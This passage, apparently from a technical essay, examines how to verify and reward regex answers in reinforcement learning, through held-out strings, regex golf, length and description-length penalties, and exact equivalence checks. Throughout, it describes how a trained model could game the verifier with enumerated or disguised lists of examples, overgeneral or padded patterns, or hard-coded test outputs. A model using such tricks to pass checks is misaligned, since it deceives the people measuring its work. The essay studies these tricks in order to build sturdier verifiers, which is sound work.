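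A list of strings can also look like a rule. If the positives included both AB1234 and AB1299, a model could merge their common beginning and write `AB12(34|99)`, which still matches only those two strings. The three order numbers share no beginning, but a model could list their halves separately:

`(AB|QZ|KT)(1234|0071|9090)`

This accepts nine strings, because any of the three letter pairs can go with any of the three numbers. A model could also list the characters that occur at each position:

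`[AKQ][BTZ][019][02][379][014]`

This expression accepts only 486 of the 6,760,000 order numbers, including the three positives, although it looks like a general pattern of two letters and four digits. Both expressions score 6/6 on the original test.

### Why renaming fails for strings and fresh examples work

The renaming test works only if an example's name is separate from its properties. "Train0" is an arbitrary label that a rule about colours doesn't need. A string's only name is its characters, which are also the properties that a regex describes. If a checker replaced every 4 with an x, AB1234 would become AB123x, and the correct expression would fail because x is not in `[0-9]`.

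The checker could replace each digit with another digit and each capital with another capital, turning AB1234 into something like CD5678, which the correct expression accepts and the enumeration rejects. But this is safe only if the rule treats all digits alike and all capitals alike. It would fail for a rule such as "starts with A" or "contains only digits from 0 to 4". The checker would need the reference regex to determine which replacements are safe, and if it has the reference, it can generate new strings from that instead.

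Such strings are called held-out positives because the correct expression accepts them and the model has not seen them. They serve the same purpose as the renamed trains, and they also catch lists by description, which renaming misses. For the order number, the verifier could draw one string at random from the 6,760,000 valid ones.

| Expression | Valid order numbers accepted | Chance of accepting one fresh positive |
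|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6,760,000 | 100% |
| Enumeration | 3 | 1 in 2.25 million |
| Separate halves | 9 | 1 in 751,000 |
| Characters by position | 486 | 1 in 13,900 |
| Overgeneral | 6,760,000 | 100% |
| Nested | 6,760,000 | 100% |

Testing on a single new string will almost certainly expose any of these lists, including the ones that look like rules. If the verifier discards strings that already appear in the prompt, an expression that simply lists the examples always fails.

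The verifier needs more strings to catch an expression that is only slightly too narrow. If an expression accepts a fraction p of the strings that the generator draws, it accepts all n independent draws with probability pⁿ. For example, `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{3}[0-8]` wrongly excludes order numbers ending in 9, so p is 0.9. It passes ten fresh positives 35% of the time, and the verifier needs 44 to bring the pass rate below 1%. If the verifier draws new strings each time it grades an answer, it also avoids making the same mistake on the same expression every time.

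Some evidence from programming suggests that hidden tests help. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built deliberately faulty verifiers for small Python tasks and tested them on 100 wrong answers, including programs that hard-coded the results of the visible tests. A verifier that checked return values on the visible tests accepted 26 of the wrong answers, but accepted none once hidden tests were added. Ray designed the wrong answers to exploit these particular faults, so this result is weak evidence of how well hidden tests would catch errors that the designer had not foreseen.

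Held-out positives cannot catch an expression that is too broad. The overgeneral and nested patterns accept every valid order number, so no fresh positive can expose them. The same is true of the regex counterpart of "eastbound if not westbound", which lists the negatives and accepts everything else:

`(?!(AB12|ab1234|123456)$).*`

The part that begins with `(?!` rejects a string if it is exactly one of the three alternatives, and `.*` accepts everything else. This expression scores 6/6 and accepts every new order number, but it also wrongly accepts new negatives such as CD12. A verifier therefore needs new positive and negative strings. It can also compute exactly which strings the answer and the reference disagree on and choose tests from those. A penalty on length can discourage long lists without any extra strings.

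Testing on fresh positive examples can also reject a reasonable answer. In Reasoning Core's example, the visible strings do not determine the hidden regex, so a model might infer "capitals and backslashes" and then fail on a fresh string that contains a colon.

Listing the examples is sometimes a correct solution. For example, Reasoning Core's `\.?T?+` matches only four strings, including the empty one. If the prompt shows all four, the verifier has no other positive examples to hold out, and an expression that lists them matches exactly the intended strings.

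## Regex golf and the search for the shortest consistent expression

When two expressions classify every string correctly, Reasoning Core's scorer gives the shorter one a higher score. This looks like a natural defence against expressions that just list the positive strings, because a list gets longer with each string while a general rule stays the same length. Programmers had already used this kind of scoring in a game called regex golf, where players try to write the shortest regex that matches every string in one list and none in another. In regex golf, an expression only has to match part of a string, so `oo` matches "hoover". Adding `^` or `$` ties the pattern to the start or end of the string.

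### Presidents and losing candidates

In January 2014 the webcomic xkcd published a 63-character regex meant to match the surnames of all elected US presidents and none of their opponents. The computer scientist Peter Norvig (2014) found that it also matched Frémont, who lost in 1856, and wrote a program to look for a better one.

His lists contain 34 winners' surnames and 34 losers' surnames, plus a garbled second spelling of Grant among the winners. He removed any loser whose surname also appeared among the winners, such as Carter, who won once and lost once.

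The program cuts each winner's name into fragments of up to four consecutive characters and adds versions in which dots replace some of the letters. "Hoover" yields `oo` and `h..v`, for example. It discards every fragment that matches a loser, but keeps each winner's full name so that a solution always exists. Each remaining fragment then gets a score:

score = 4 × (winners it matches) − (its number of characters).

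The fragment `j` matches Jefferson, Jackson and Johnson, so it scores 11, while `oo` matches Roosevelt, Coolidge and Hoover and scores 10. The program takes the highest-scoring fragment, crosses off the winners it matches, and repeats this with the names that are left. Finally, it joins the chosen fragments with "or". This is a greedy method for set cover, the problem of covering a whole collection with subsets of the least total weight (here, length). It is fast, but it doesn't always find the shortest answer.

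The result joins 14 fragments, beginning with `a.a|i..n|j|oo`, into a 53-character expression that makes no mistakes on the two lists. The fragment `i..n` covers Madison, Harrison, Eisenhower and Nixon, which all have an i three places before an n. Later elections added the surnames Trump and Biden to the winners and Harris to the losers. Of these three, Norvig's expression classifies only Biden correctly. The comic's own expression correctly rejects Harris, but Explain xkcd's *1313*, a fan wiki's page on the comic, points out that the expression misses both new winners.

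Nobody should expect a regex to predict elections, so this failure is unsurprising. The last example in Norvig's notebook is more telling because its lists do follow a rule: one contains 21 multiples of three and the other 21 numbers that are not multiples of three. The program found this 44-character answer:

`.17|4.2|1.4|06|55|009|37|0.2|00$|191|015|003`

The shorter regex rejects 000000018, which is a multiple of three, and accepts 000000100, which is not. A standard construction for matching exactly the multiples of three keeps track of the remainder after each digit and takes 107 characters, so a player who submitted it would lose to one who submitted the shorter regex.

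### When a short answer does find the rule

Bartoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2014) used a different search method in *Playing Regex Golf with Genetic Programming*. Their program keeps a population of candidate expressions, stored as trees, and repeatedly changes and recombines them, favouring those with fewer errors and fewer characters. On 16 problems from a popular regex golf website, its results ranked between sixth and eighth among human players. As Bartoli and colleagues noted in their entry for a prize, the game places no requirements on strings outside the two lists, so the 44-character answer above is fully correct under its rules.

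The website's scoring formula combines correctness and length:

score = W × (M − U) − length,

where M is the number of strings correctly matched, U is the number wrongly matched, and W is a weight for the problem. A later comparison of search methods by de Almeida Farzat and de Oliveira Barros (2021), in *Automatic generation of regular expressions for the Regex Golf challenge*, used the same formula. Their own method, a local search, makes small changes to one expression and keeps the best result. The table shows three of their 15 problems.

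| Problem | Maximum | Norvig's method | Genetic programming | Local search | Best human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples (multiples of three) | 630 | 589 | 430 | 580 | 596 |
| Prime (prime lengths) | 300 | −398 | 188 | 153 | 286 |
| Powers (lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) | 110 | −1,969 | 51 | 15 | 93 |

The best human answer to Prime comes very close to the real rule. The strings are runs of x's, and the answer is `^(?!(..+)\1+$)`. The group `(..+)` captures a block of at least two characters and `\1+` repeats it, so the part after `(?!` matches any string made of two or more copies of that block. Those strings have composite lengths, so rejecting them leaves the prime lengths, along with 0 and 1, which are not prime. Runs of x's differ only in length, so a short answer has few accidental patterns to exploit. The digits in Triples contain many such patterns, and even the best human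 answer there is a list of fragments such as `55` and `.17`.

On the Powers puzzle, a score that subtracts length from correctness ranked an incorrect expression above a correct one. Norvig's method listed all eleven positive strings, the longest of which has 1,024 characters. The list is correct, but its 2,079 characters brought the score down to −1,969. The local search returned `^..?$`, which matches only the two shortest positives and scores 15.

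### The Regular Expression Inference challenge

Valizadeh, Gorinski and colleagues (2024), in *Correct and Optimal*, turned the search for the shortest expression into a benchmark for machine learning. Each problem consists of a finite set P of positive strings, a finite set N of negative strings, and a cost function. A solution is a regex r with two properties:

- It is precise, which means that it accepts every string in P and rejects every string in N.
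- It is minimal, which means that no precise expression costs less than r.

The cost function adds a fixed amount for each symbol and each operator. Operators include the star, the question mark (which makes a part optional), "or", and concatenation (which places one part after another). Parentheses add nothing. Under uniform cost, every symbol and operator adds 1.

In one of the paper's examples, the set of positives P contains 10, 100, 101, 1000, 1001, 1010 and 1011, and the negatives are the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 11 and 010. Joining the positives with "or" always gives a precise, if trivial, expression. In this example, that expression has a uniform cost of 47, while `10(0|1)*`, which accepts every string of zeros and ones that starts with 10, has a cost of 8.

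A small change to the weights can reverse such a preference. The expression `10(0|1)?(0|1)?` has a cost of 13 and accepts exactly the seven positives, so it is a compact list. If the star's cost is 7 instead of 1, the cost of `10(0|1)*` rises to 14 and the compact list has the lower cost. Valizadeh and colleagues point out that a designer can rule out an operator by giving it a higher cost than the whole trivial solution.

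Giving stars a low weight has the opposite effect. In another example, the only positive string is 010011, and each symbol adds 20 to an expression's total, each concatenation 45 and each star 3. Writing out the string gives a total of 345. The minimal solution is `0(10*)*`, with a total of 156, which accepts 0 and the infinitely many strings that start with 01.

Valizadeh and colleagues produced the correct answers with a search program that runs on graphics processors and finds a minimal expression for each problem. They limited the strings to zeros and ones because the search was not feasible for an alphabet as large as ASCII. They then compared several baselines on 23,489 test problems. The last column gives the average ratio of a precise answer's cost to the minimum cost.

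| Baseline | Precise | Precise and minimal | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the positives | 100% | 0.5% | 3.86 |
| Best expression found in the training data | 97.5% | 17.3% | 1.07 |
| ReGPT, best of 1,000 answers | 85.9% | 13.5% | 1.09 |
| StarChatβ, best of 10 answers | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 2.16 |

ReGPT is a model of about 300 million parameters that the team trained on the challenge's data. StarChatβ, a general code model with 15.5 billion parameters, dates from 2023 and was given only a few examples in its prompt, so its result is a poor guide to what current models can do. ReGPT's 85.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because most test problems come from sets in which the same strings appear up to 20 times with different costs, split between the training and test data. On the smaller test set with the same operators but no such repetition, ReGPT's precision was 9.9%.

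The cost ratio is easy to game because it leaves out failed answers. On that smaller test set, ReGPT limited to ten attempts had a cost ratio of 1.08, better than the 1.15 for the best expressions in the training data. But it solved only 10 of the 606 problems, while those expressions solved 302. The challenge therefore ranks entries only by the share of all problems with a precise and minimal answer.

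The challenge draws the strings in P and N at random, so there is no hidden regex to find. Like regex golf, it measures how well a system optimises, and even a perfect entry would be little evidence that the system can find rules.

### Counting characters in the order-number task

For the order number, the overgeneral pattern `[A-Z].{5}` has 9 characters and the correct `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}` has 16. The nested expression has 17. A list of k positives has 7k − 1 characters, six for each string and one for each bar between them.

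A list of two positives has 13 characters and is shorter than the correct answer, but a list of three has 20 and is longer. The disguised lists from the previous section are longer still, at 26 and 29 characters. Lists stay short for longer when the positives resemble each other. If they all begin with AB12 and only the last two digits differ, a list of three such as `AB12(34|99|07)` has 14 characters, and only a fourth positive makes it longer than the correct answer.

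The overgeneral pattern stays at 9 characters no matter how many positive strings there are. Once a negative string rules it out, the next wrong pattern may still be shorter than the correct one. Each pattern below passes the original six tests and rejects the strings in the rows above it.

| Wrong pattern | Characters | Negative string that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| `[A-Z].{5}` | 9 | AB12x4 |
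| `[A-Z]+\d{4}` | 11 | ABC1234 |
| `.[A-Z]\d{4}` | 11 | aB1234 |
| `[A-Z].\d{4}` | 11 | Ab1234 |

The shorthand `\d` for a digit also shortens the correct answer to 13 characters. But the wrong pattern `[A-Z]{2}..\d.`, which is also 13 characters long, still passes after all four additions. For instance, it accepts `ABxy1!`.

A length penalty can only rank the expressions that pass the check. If a wrong expression passes and is shorter than every correct one, it gets a higher reward than any of them, whatever the size of the penalty.

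### What should count as short

Replacing `[0-9]` with `\d` saves three characters without making the rule any simpler, so a penalty on characters partly rewards knowing abbreviations. Some abbreviations also change which strings match. The local search of de Almeida Farzat and de Oliveira Barros includes a step that replaces `[a-zA-Z0-9]` with `\w`, which saves nine characters but also matches the underscore. This does no harm in golf unless it changes which of the listed strings match.

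Assigning costs to symbols and operators avoids rewarding abbreviations, but the designer must then choose a cost for character classes. The inference challenge's notation has no classes, dots or repetition counts, so `[0-9]` becomes ten symbols joined by nine "or" operators, for a total of 19 under uniform cost. `[A-Z]` comes to 51. The table compares this method with one that assigns a cost of 1 to each class, dot and count. Both assume an alphabet of 95 printable characters.

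| Expression | Characters | Classes written out | Classes cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overgeneral | 9 | 1,001 | 4 |
| Correct | 16 | 183 | 5 |
| List of two positives | 13 | 23 | 23 |
| List of three positives | 20 | 35 | 35 |

If each class is written out in full, the overgeneral pattern is by far the longest, because its dot stands for 95 symbols and occurs five times. But a list is then shorter than the correct answer until there are 16 positives. If a class counts as 1, a list is longer than the correct answer even with one positive, and the overgeneral pattern is again the shortest. A designer can discourage either failure by choosing how to count classes, but not both. One way to address this is to add a penalty for how loosely an expression fits the positive strings.

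### Putting the penalty into a reward

A simple reward would be the fraction of strings classified correctly minus a penalty for each character. With a penalty of 0.05, the correct 16-character expression scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The pattern `.*`, which accepts everything, scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so a useless answer beats a correct one. The same fault let `^..?$` outscore Norvig's correct list on Powers. A penalty below about 0.036 fixes it here, but the safe limit depends on the lengths and tests in each task.

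Reasoning Core avoids the fault by applying its penalty only at full accuracy. A cap can then keep long correct answers above failures. Suppose an answer with any error gets 0, and every other answer gets

1 − 0.01 × (length, or 50 if the expression is longer).

Every passing answer scores at least 0.5. The overgeneral pattern scores 0.91, the list of two 0.87, the correct expression 0.84 and the list of three 0.80.

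GRPO can magnify these small differences because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers in a group pass, their rewards differ only because of length. One shorter, overgeneral pattern among seven equally long correct expressions gets an advantage of +2.65, and each correct expression gets −0.38. The size of the length penalty cancels out, so 0.0001 per character would give the same result as 0.01, ignoring the tiny constant in the formula.

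The same arithmetic can also favor the correct expression. If a group contains seven lists of three positives and one correct expression, the correct one gets +2.65, whereas an ordinary pass-or-fail reward would give it zero. The penalty can therefore provide a training signal when every answer passes, but it can push training either toward the correct expression or away from it.

Comparing an answer's length with that of the reference regex keeps much of this benefit. A verifier could give full reward to any passing answer no longer than the reference, and multiply the reward of a longer one by (reference length / answer length). With a reference of 16 characters, the list of three gets 0.8, while the correct expression, the overgeneral pattern and the list of two all get 1. The penalty no longer favors a shorter wrong answer over a correct one, but it doesn't favor the correct one either.

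The method depends on how concise the reference is. Reasoning Core's printed reference is five characters longer than necessary, so an answer could also be five characters too long without penalty. The shortest consistent expression would be a better standard, but finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case.

Penalising answers that are much shorter than the reference would count against the 9-character overgeneral pattern, but it would also count against `[A-Z]{2}\d{4}`, a correct 13-character pattern that is also shorter than the reference. A policy could get around the rule by padding the overgeneral pattern to `[A-Z].{2}.{3}`, which also has 13 characters.

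This argument rests on arithmetic alone, without training results. Valizadeh and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning with cost as the reward, leaving it to future work. Liu and colleagues prompted a model to write simpler regexes, which involves no training.

### Correct answers that have to be long

Some rules have no short expression. Suppose the two letters of an order number had to be one of 27 country codes that follow no pattern. A correct regex would have to list all 27, which takes 82 characters including the enclosing parentheses. `[A-Z]{2}` takes eight and passes unless a negative example contains a pair of capitals that is not a valid code. A length penalty meant to discourage lists would therefore count against the correct regex.

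The same problem arises with the multiples of three, where no list is involved. On the golf site's scale, the 107-character expression for the real rule would score 523 out of 630, below the best human answer's 596. Capping the penalty at 40 characters would only tie the correct expression with Norvig's 44-character answer, as would using the correct expression as the reference. For the correct expression to score higher, the verifier must test a string on which the two give different results, such as 000000018.

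## Description length as a balance between listing and overgeneralising

A length penalty counts against a list of the positive strings, but it favours an overgeneral pattern because it is short. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, adds a second penalty that rises as a pattern gets looser. This makes it possible to compare expressions even without negative strings.

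The idea comes from data compression. Suppose a sender has to transmit some order numbers using as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a regex, then identifies each order number among the strings that the regex accepts. Picking one of N equally likely strings takes log₂ N bits, so for k order numbers

total = bits for the pattern + k × log₂(number of strings the pattern accepts).

The best pattern is the one with the lowest total description length. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* treats learning in general as compression, since any regularity in the data can shorten its description.

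### The order number in bits

With an alphabet of 95 printable characters, each character of a pattern takes log₂ 95, or about 6.57, bits to encode. The table gives the totals for three, four and five positive strings.

| Expression | Bits for the pattern | Bits per string | 3 strings | 4 strings | 5 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 105.1 | 22.7 | 173 | 196 | 219 |
| Overgeneral | 59.1 | 37.5 | 172 | 209 | 247 |
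| Enumeration of k strings | 46.0k − 6.6 | log₂ k | 136 | 185 | 235 |

With three strings, the enumeration clearly has the lowest total, although a plain length penalty would rank it behind the correct expression. Its four extra characters add 26 bits, but identifying the three strings then takes only 5 bits instead of 68, so the second term favours listing here. From the fifth string on, the correct expression has the lowest total of the three expressions. Its lead keeps growing because each new string adds about 23 bits to its total, 38 to the overgeneral pattern's and more than 46 to the enumeration's.

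However, these are only three candidates. The pattern `..[0-9]{4}`, which accepts any two characters followed by four digits, totals 198 bits at five strings, and its total stays below the correct expression's until the eleventh string. Its two dots make the pattern 39 bits shorter and add less than 4 bits per string. The negatives ab1234 and 123456 would rule it out, but `[A-Z].[0-9]{4}` rejects all three original negatives and still has a lower total than the correct expression until the eighth string.

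### XTRACT and document schemas

*XTRACT* (Garofalakis, Gionis and colleagues, 2000) was an early system that used this principle to infer regexes for XML, a format that stores data in nested, named elements. A document type descriptor (DTD) gives a regex for the sequence of elements allowed inside each element, such as a title followed by any number of authors. Many XML documents come without a DTD, so *XTRACT* was designed to infer one from the sequences found in the documents, which are all positive examples.

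They illustrate the score with the sequences ab, abab and ababab, at a cost of one unit per character:

- `(a|b)*` accepts any mixture of a's and b's. It costs 6 to write and 15 to identify the sequences, since abab requires the number of repetitions and then four choices between a and b. The total is 21.
- `ab|abab|ababab` costs 14 to write and 3 to identify the sequences, for a total of 17.
- `(ab)*` costs 5 to write and 3 to identify the sequences, because the number of repetitions is enough. The total is 8.

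Three examples are enough here because each longer sequence repeats the same part. Order numbers have no such repetition inside them.

In the full encoding, each character of a DTD takes log₂(n + 6) bits, rounded up, where n is the number of element names and 6 is the number of operator signs. Choosing among m alternatives takes log₂ m bits, also rounded up. A repetition count has no upper limit, so the encoder writes a 1 for each binary digit of the count, then a 0, then the count in binary. Four becomes the seven bits 1110100.

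XTRACT searches in three stages. It first replaces repeated parts and clusters of symbols in each sequence with starred expressions, trying several thresholds for how readily to generalise. It then factors out common parts, turning `ac|ad|bc|bd` into `(a|b)(c|d)`. Finally, it selects a set of candidates that together cover all the sequences with the shortest total description length, and joins them with "or". This last stage is a facility location problem, like choosing which warehouses to open given a fixed cost for each warehouse and a delivery cost for each customer. It is NP-hard, so XTRACT uses an approximation. The original sequences always remain among the candidates, so the search can still return a plain list.

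Garofalakis and colleagues tested XTRACT on ten synthetic DTDs and six from a newspaper industry standard. By their count, it recovered all ten synthetic DTDs and five of the real ones, while DDbE, an IBM tool, recovered one synthetic DTD and two real ones. One of XTRACT's five real answers is doubtful, because the paper prints `(a(bc)*d)*` where the original is `(a(bc)+d)*`, and the printed answer also accepts `ad`. The synthetic test also favoured XTRACT, because its DTDs were made of the kinds of parts XTRACT looks for and each test supplied between 500 and 1,000 different sequences, far more than a prompt for a regex task would normally contain.

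### Regex+ and a handful of examples

In *Regex+*, Barbone, Pertseva and colleagues (2022) aimed to infer a regex from only a few positive strings. But E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can learn every regular language from positive examples alone. As Bex, Gelade and colleagues (2010) explain in *Learning Deterministic Regular Expressions for the Inference of Schemas from XML Data*, the proof covers any class of languages that contains every nonempty finite language and at least one infinite one. The strings a learner has seen could be the whole language or a sample from the infinite one.

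Regex+ leaves out the general "or", so an expression cannot be a plain list of alternatives. An expression is a sequence of pieces, each of which is a literal string or one of five character classes. A class may have a plus sign, and any piece may be optional, so a row of optional strings can still come close to a list.

The score minimises

−log P(regex) − log P(examples | regex).

The first term comes from fixed probabilities for each kind of piece. The second measures how likely the regex, used as a generator of strings, was to produce the examples. An event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to describe, so this is the same trade-off as before. Regex+ uses natural logarithms, which changes the unit but not the ranking.

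For three student email addresses at ucsd.edu, Barbone and colleagues compare these expressions:

| Expression | Cost of the regex | Cost of the examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[a-z]+@[a-z]+\.[a-z]+` | 20.9 | 171.0 | 191.9 |
| `[a-z]+@ucsd\.edu` | 55.4 | 82.3 | 137.7 |
| The three names, each optional, then `@ucsd\.edu` | 173.5 | 6.2 | 179.7 |

The search relies on the total being a sum over the pieces of the regex. For each example, the program builds a graph whose points are positions in the string and whose links are pieces that match the text between two positions. It combines the graphs so that each path through the result corresponds to a regex that matches every example. It then finds the path with the lowest total, without having to score the possible expressions one at a time.

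Regex+ solved nine of 122 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Regel-PBE, an earlier program that searches through candidate expressions, solved two when, like Regex+, it received only positive examples. The Regex+ grammar can express only 22 of the 122 correct answers, and many questions had too few examples for anyone to guess the rule. Eight programmers each tried 20 of the questions using only the examples, and 14 of their 160 attempts were correct.

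Barbone and colleagues then added four positive examples to each of the 22 questions whose answers fit the grammar. Regex+ solved 17 (77%), compared with five for GitHub Copilot, a code-writing model, and three for Regel-PBE. When the score included only the description length of the examples, Regex+ solved none, because its answers were too close to the examples. With only the description length of the regex, it solved seven. This is good evidence that both terms are needed, but the test made a high success rate easier to reach. The researchers chose the added examples so that a person could guess the rule, and they counted a question as solved if the right answer was among the program's top five, whereas a reward for a single answer would depend on which expression ranked first.

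### How much the encoding decides

The weights behind Regex+'s printed totals are 2.4 for a class such as `[0-9]` and 5.8 for a literal character. With these weights, the correct order-number expression totals 61.6 for the three original positives, compared with 63.1 for `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]+` and at least 82 for a list of the three strings. Three examples are therefore enough to give the correct expression the lowest total of these options, whereas with 6.57 bits per character it needed eleven to beat `..[0-9]{4}`. The difference arises because the designers set the weights knowing that people often use whole classes of letters and digits.

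A model trained on the score could exploit such choices. Each character adds to the description length, so abbreviations such as `\d` improve the score, just as they do under a plain length penalty. In XTRACT, as Bex and colleagues point out, the encoded length of the examples also depends on how the expression is written. Two expressions that match the same strings can therefore differ both in their own length and in the encoded length of the examples.

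If an expression matches infinitely many strings, they cannot all be equally likely, so the score needs some distribution over lengths. XTRACT gets one from its code for repetition counts, which uses fewer bits for small counts. Regex+ assumes that after each character matched by `[0-9]+`, the ten possible digits and the end of the string are equally likely. This assumption can affect the ranking. Given four nine-digit numbers beginning with 09, Regex+ ranked `09\d+` first with a score of 91.1 and the intended `09\d{7}` second with 92.9. With the same weights, a fifth number would have reversed the order.

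Bex and colleagues instead count only strings of length up to 2m + 1, where m is the number of symbols in the expression. The count therefore depends on how the expression is written. `a+` and `aa*` describe the same language, but they accept three and five strings within their respective limits. *Learning Restricted Regular Expressions with Interleaving* (2019) removes this difference by basing the limit on the alphabet's size.

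The experiments by Bex and colleagues also contain the strongest evidence against relying on description length. Their program inferred each DTD expression from 300 example sequences and chose among its candidates either by an MDL score or by taking the one that accepted the fewest strings. For expressions with five different symbols, the MDL score picked a candidate with exactly the right language 21% of the time, while the fewest-strings rule did so 98% of the time. The fewest-strings rule would normally choose a list, but the program allowed each symbol at most four times in an expression, which ruled out long lists.

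The particular MDL formula may be partly responsible. As printed, it counts the looseness of the language once for each string length instead of once for each example. A loose pattern is therefore not penalised 300 times for 300 examples, whereas it would be in the order-number calculation.

### Description length as a training reward

Nobody appears to have used a description-length score as the reward in RLVR for regexes. The closest case is Hewitt, Le and Tenenbaum (2020), in *Learning to learn generative programs with Memoised Wake-Sleep*. They trained a neural network to propose regexes for sets of five strings taken from spreadsheet columns, such as dates, postcodes and prices. For each set, the program kept the proposals with the highest value of

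P(regex) × P(strings | regex).

The negative logarithm of this product is a description length, so the program was storing the shortest descriptions it had found. It then trained the network to produce regexes from this store. It also learned the probabilities of the regexes, so forms that appeared in many columns got shorter descriptions.

On 1,500 sets of strings from spreadsheet columns, the method assigned higher probability to unseen strings from the same columns than two other training methods did. Hewitt and colleagues did not measure how often it found the right regex, because the columns don't come with one. The training differs from RLVR because the network learns to reproduce stored answers instead of receiving a reward from a verifier for each new answer.

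Rewarding lower order-number totals directly would be risky when the prompt shows only three strings. In a GRPO group with seven correct expressions and one enumeration, the enumeration would get the same large advantage that a length penalty gives to a lone overgeneral pattern. In Reasoning Core's printed example, 186 six-character ranges fit the strings, and the narrowest, `[B-^]+`, would earn more than the hidden `[9-a]+`.

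A verifier that can generate new positive strings could use them for the second term instead of the strings in the prompt. An expression that only lists the prompt's strings would then fail, because it can't describe strings it doesn't accept. With twenty new order numbers, the correct expression totals 559 bits, compared with 583 for `[A-Z].[0-9]{4}`, 594 for `..[0-9]{4}` and 810 for the overgeneral pattern. The verifier would need the reference regex to generate the positives, but no negative strings.

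## Rewarding equivalence to a reference expression in SemRegex and SoftRegex

Besides generating new strings from a reference regex, a verifier can check whether the model's answer accepts exactly the same strings as the reference and give the reward only if it does. Overgeneral patterns and lists of examples then fail because they don't match the same set of strings. SemRegex and SoftRegex, built before large language models became the usual approach to the task, trained regex generators with rewards of this kind.

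### SemRegex

*SemRegex* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used a small recurrent neural network to turn English descriptions into regexes. The network read the description word by word and wrote the regex character by character. Earlier systems trained such networks to reproduce the text of the reference regex, which penalizes correct answers written differently. For "lines that start with an uppercase vowel and end with X", `([AEIOUaeiou]&[A-Z]).*X` and `([AEIOU].*)&(.*X)` are both correct. (`&` means that a string must match both patterns.) If the training data contain only the first, training the network to copy it makes the second less likely.

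SemRegex trained its network with 100 rounds of copying, then 40 rounds of reinforcement learning. The network wrote ten expressions for each description, and each expression received a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. The training program subtracted the mean of the ten rewards from each one, as GRPO does, but did not divide by the standard deviation.

Zhong and colleagues judged correctness in two ways. The first converts the network's expression and the reference into DFAs, machines that read a string once and accept or reject it, and compares the machines to decide exactly whether the expressions are equivalent. The second runs the network's expression on test strings generated from the reference and requires it to pass them all. They meant the second method for languages such as Python, where no exact test is available, and tried it with random strings and with strings chosen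 to distinguish the reference from the network's most likely mistakes.

The table gives the share of test descriptions for which each system wrote an expression equivalent to the reference. KB13 has 824 descriptions written by people. NL-RX-Synth has 10,000 descriptions generated from a small grammar, and NL-RX-Turk has the same descriptions reworded by paid workers.

| Training | KB13 | NL-RX-Synth | NL-RX-Turk |
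|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the reference (Deep-Regex, an earlier system) | 65.6% | 88.7% | 58.2% |
| SemRegex, exact equivalence | 78.2% | 91.6% | 62.3% |
| SemRegex, chosen strings | 77.5% | 90.2% | 61.3% |
| SemRegex, random strings | 66.5% | 90.2% | 59.5% |

The exact reward helped most on KB13, the smallest dataset, where the network had few references to copy. After the switch to reinforcement learning, the share of answers equivalent to the reference kept rising, while the share identical to it hardly changed. The network was therefore learning to write correct expressions that differed from the reference.

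The last row shows how much false positives can reduce the gain. With random strings, the tests accepted 10.2% of the network's expressions even though the exact test rejected them, and most of the gain on KB13 disappeared. With chosen strings the figure was 3.7%, and most of the gain remained. The 0.7-point difference from the exact reward on KB13 amounts to one or two of about 206 test descriptions.

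### The exact test step by step

The test first turns each regex into a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), a set of states joined by arrows labeled with characters. A literal becomes one arrow, "or" becomes a fork, and a star becomes a loop. The NFA accepts a string if the labels along at least one path from the start state to an accepting state form that string. Several arrows leaving a state can have the same label, so one string can have many paths.

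The second step converts each NFA into a DFA, in which every state has exactly one arrow for each character, so a string has only one route. Each DFA state stands for the set of all NFA states that the NFA could have reached with the characters read so far.

The third step combines the two DFAs into one machine, called the product, that runs them side by side. Each state of the product is a pair of states, one from each DFA, and each character moves both DFAs. In the fourth step, the program searches outward from the pair of start states. If it reaches a pair in which one DFA accepts and the other rejects, the two languages differ, and the characters along the path form a distinguishing string. If it visits every reachable pair without finding such a pair, the expressions are equivalent.

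For the order number, the verifier compares `[A-Z].{5}` with the reference `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{4}`. Each DFA has eight states. States 0 to 6 track how many characters have been read, and the eighth is a dead state for strings that can no longer match. Both expressions treat all capitals alike, all digits alike and all other characters alike, so the search follows three arrows from each pair of states instead of 95. The table shows the route for `A!!!!!`.

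| Characters read | Overgeneral pattern | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A! | 2 | dead |
| A!! | 3 | dead |
| A!!! | 4 | dead |
| A!!!! | 5 | dead |
| A!!!!! | 6, accepts | dead, rejects |

The search can reach 13 of the 64 possible pairs, and only the pair in the last row is a disagreement. One disagreement is enough to give the overgeneral pattern a reward of 0.

SemRegex used a variant of this test. It reduced each DFA to its smallest form by merging states that give the same result for every possible continuation. Equivalent expressions have the same smallest DFA, apart from state names, so comparing these DFAs gives the same verdict as the product.

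The test also rejects the enumeration, which doesn't accept CD5678, and the nested expression, which accepts extra strings such as A1234. If the task had asked for one or more capitals followed by four digits, the nested expression, `([A-Z]+)+[0-9]{4}`, would have passed. A DFA doesn't record how the expression was written, so the exact test cannot detect that a backtracking engine would be slow to run it.

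### SoftRegex and the learned judge

The exact equivalence test slowed training. *SoftRegex* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with a second neural network, EQ_Reg, which takes two expressions as text and estimates the probability that they are equivalent. SoftRegex used that probability as the reward. It trained at least 3.6 times faster than SemRegex with about the same accuracy (78.2% on KB13, 91.4% on NL-RX-Synth and 62.8% on NL-RX-Turk).

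Park and colleagues trained EQ_Reg on about 200,000 labelled pairs of random expressions. They evaluated it by F1-score, which is 1 when the model makes no errors and falls as false acceptances or false rejections increase. EQ_Reg scored 0.986 on expressions nested as deeply as those in its training data, 0.868 on expressions one level deeper and 0.853 on expressions two levels deeper.

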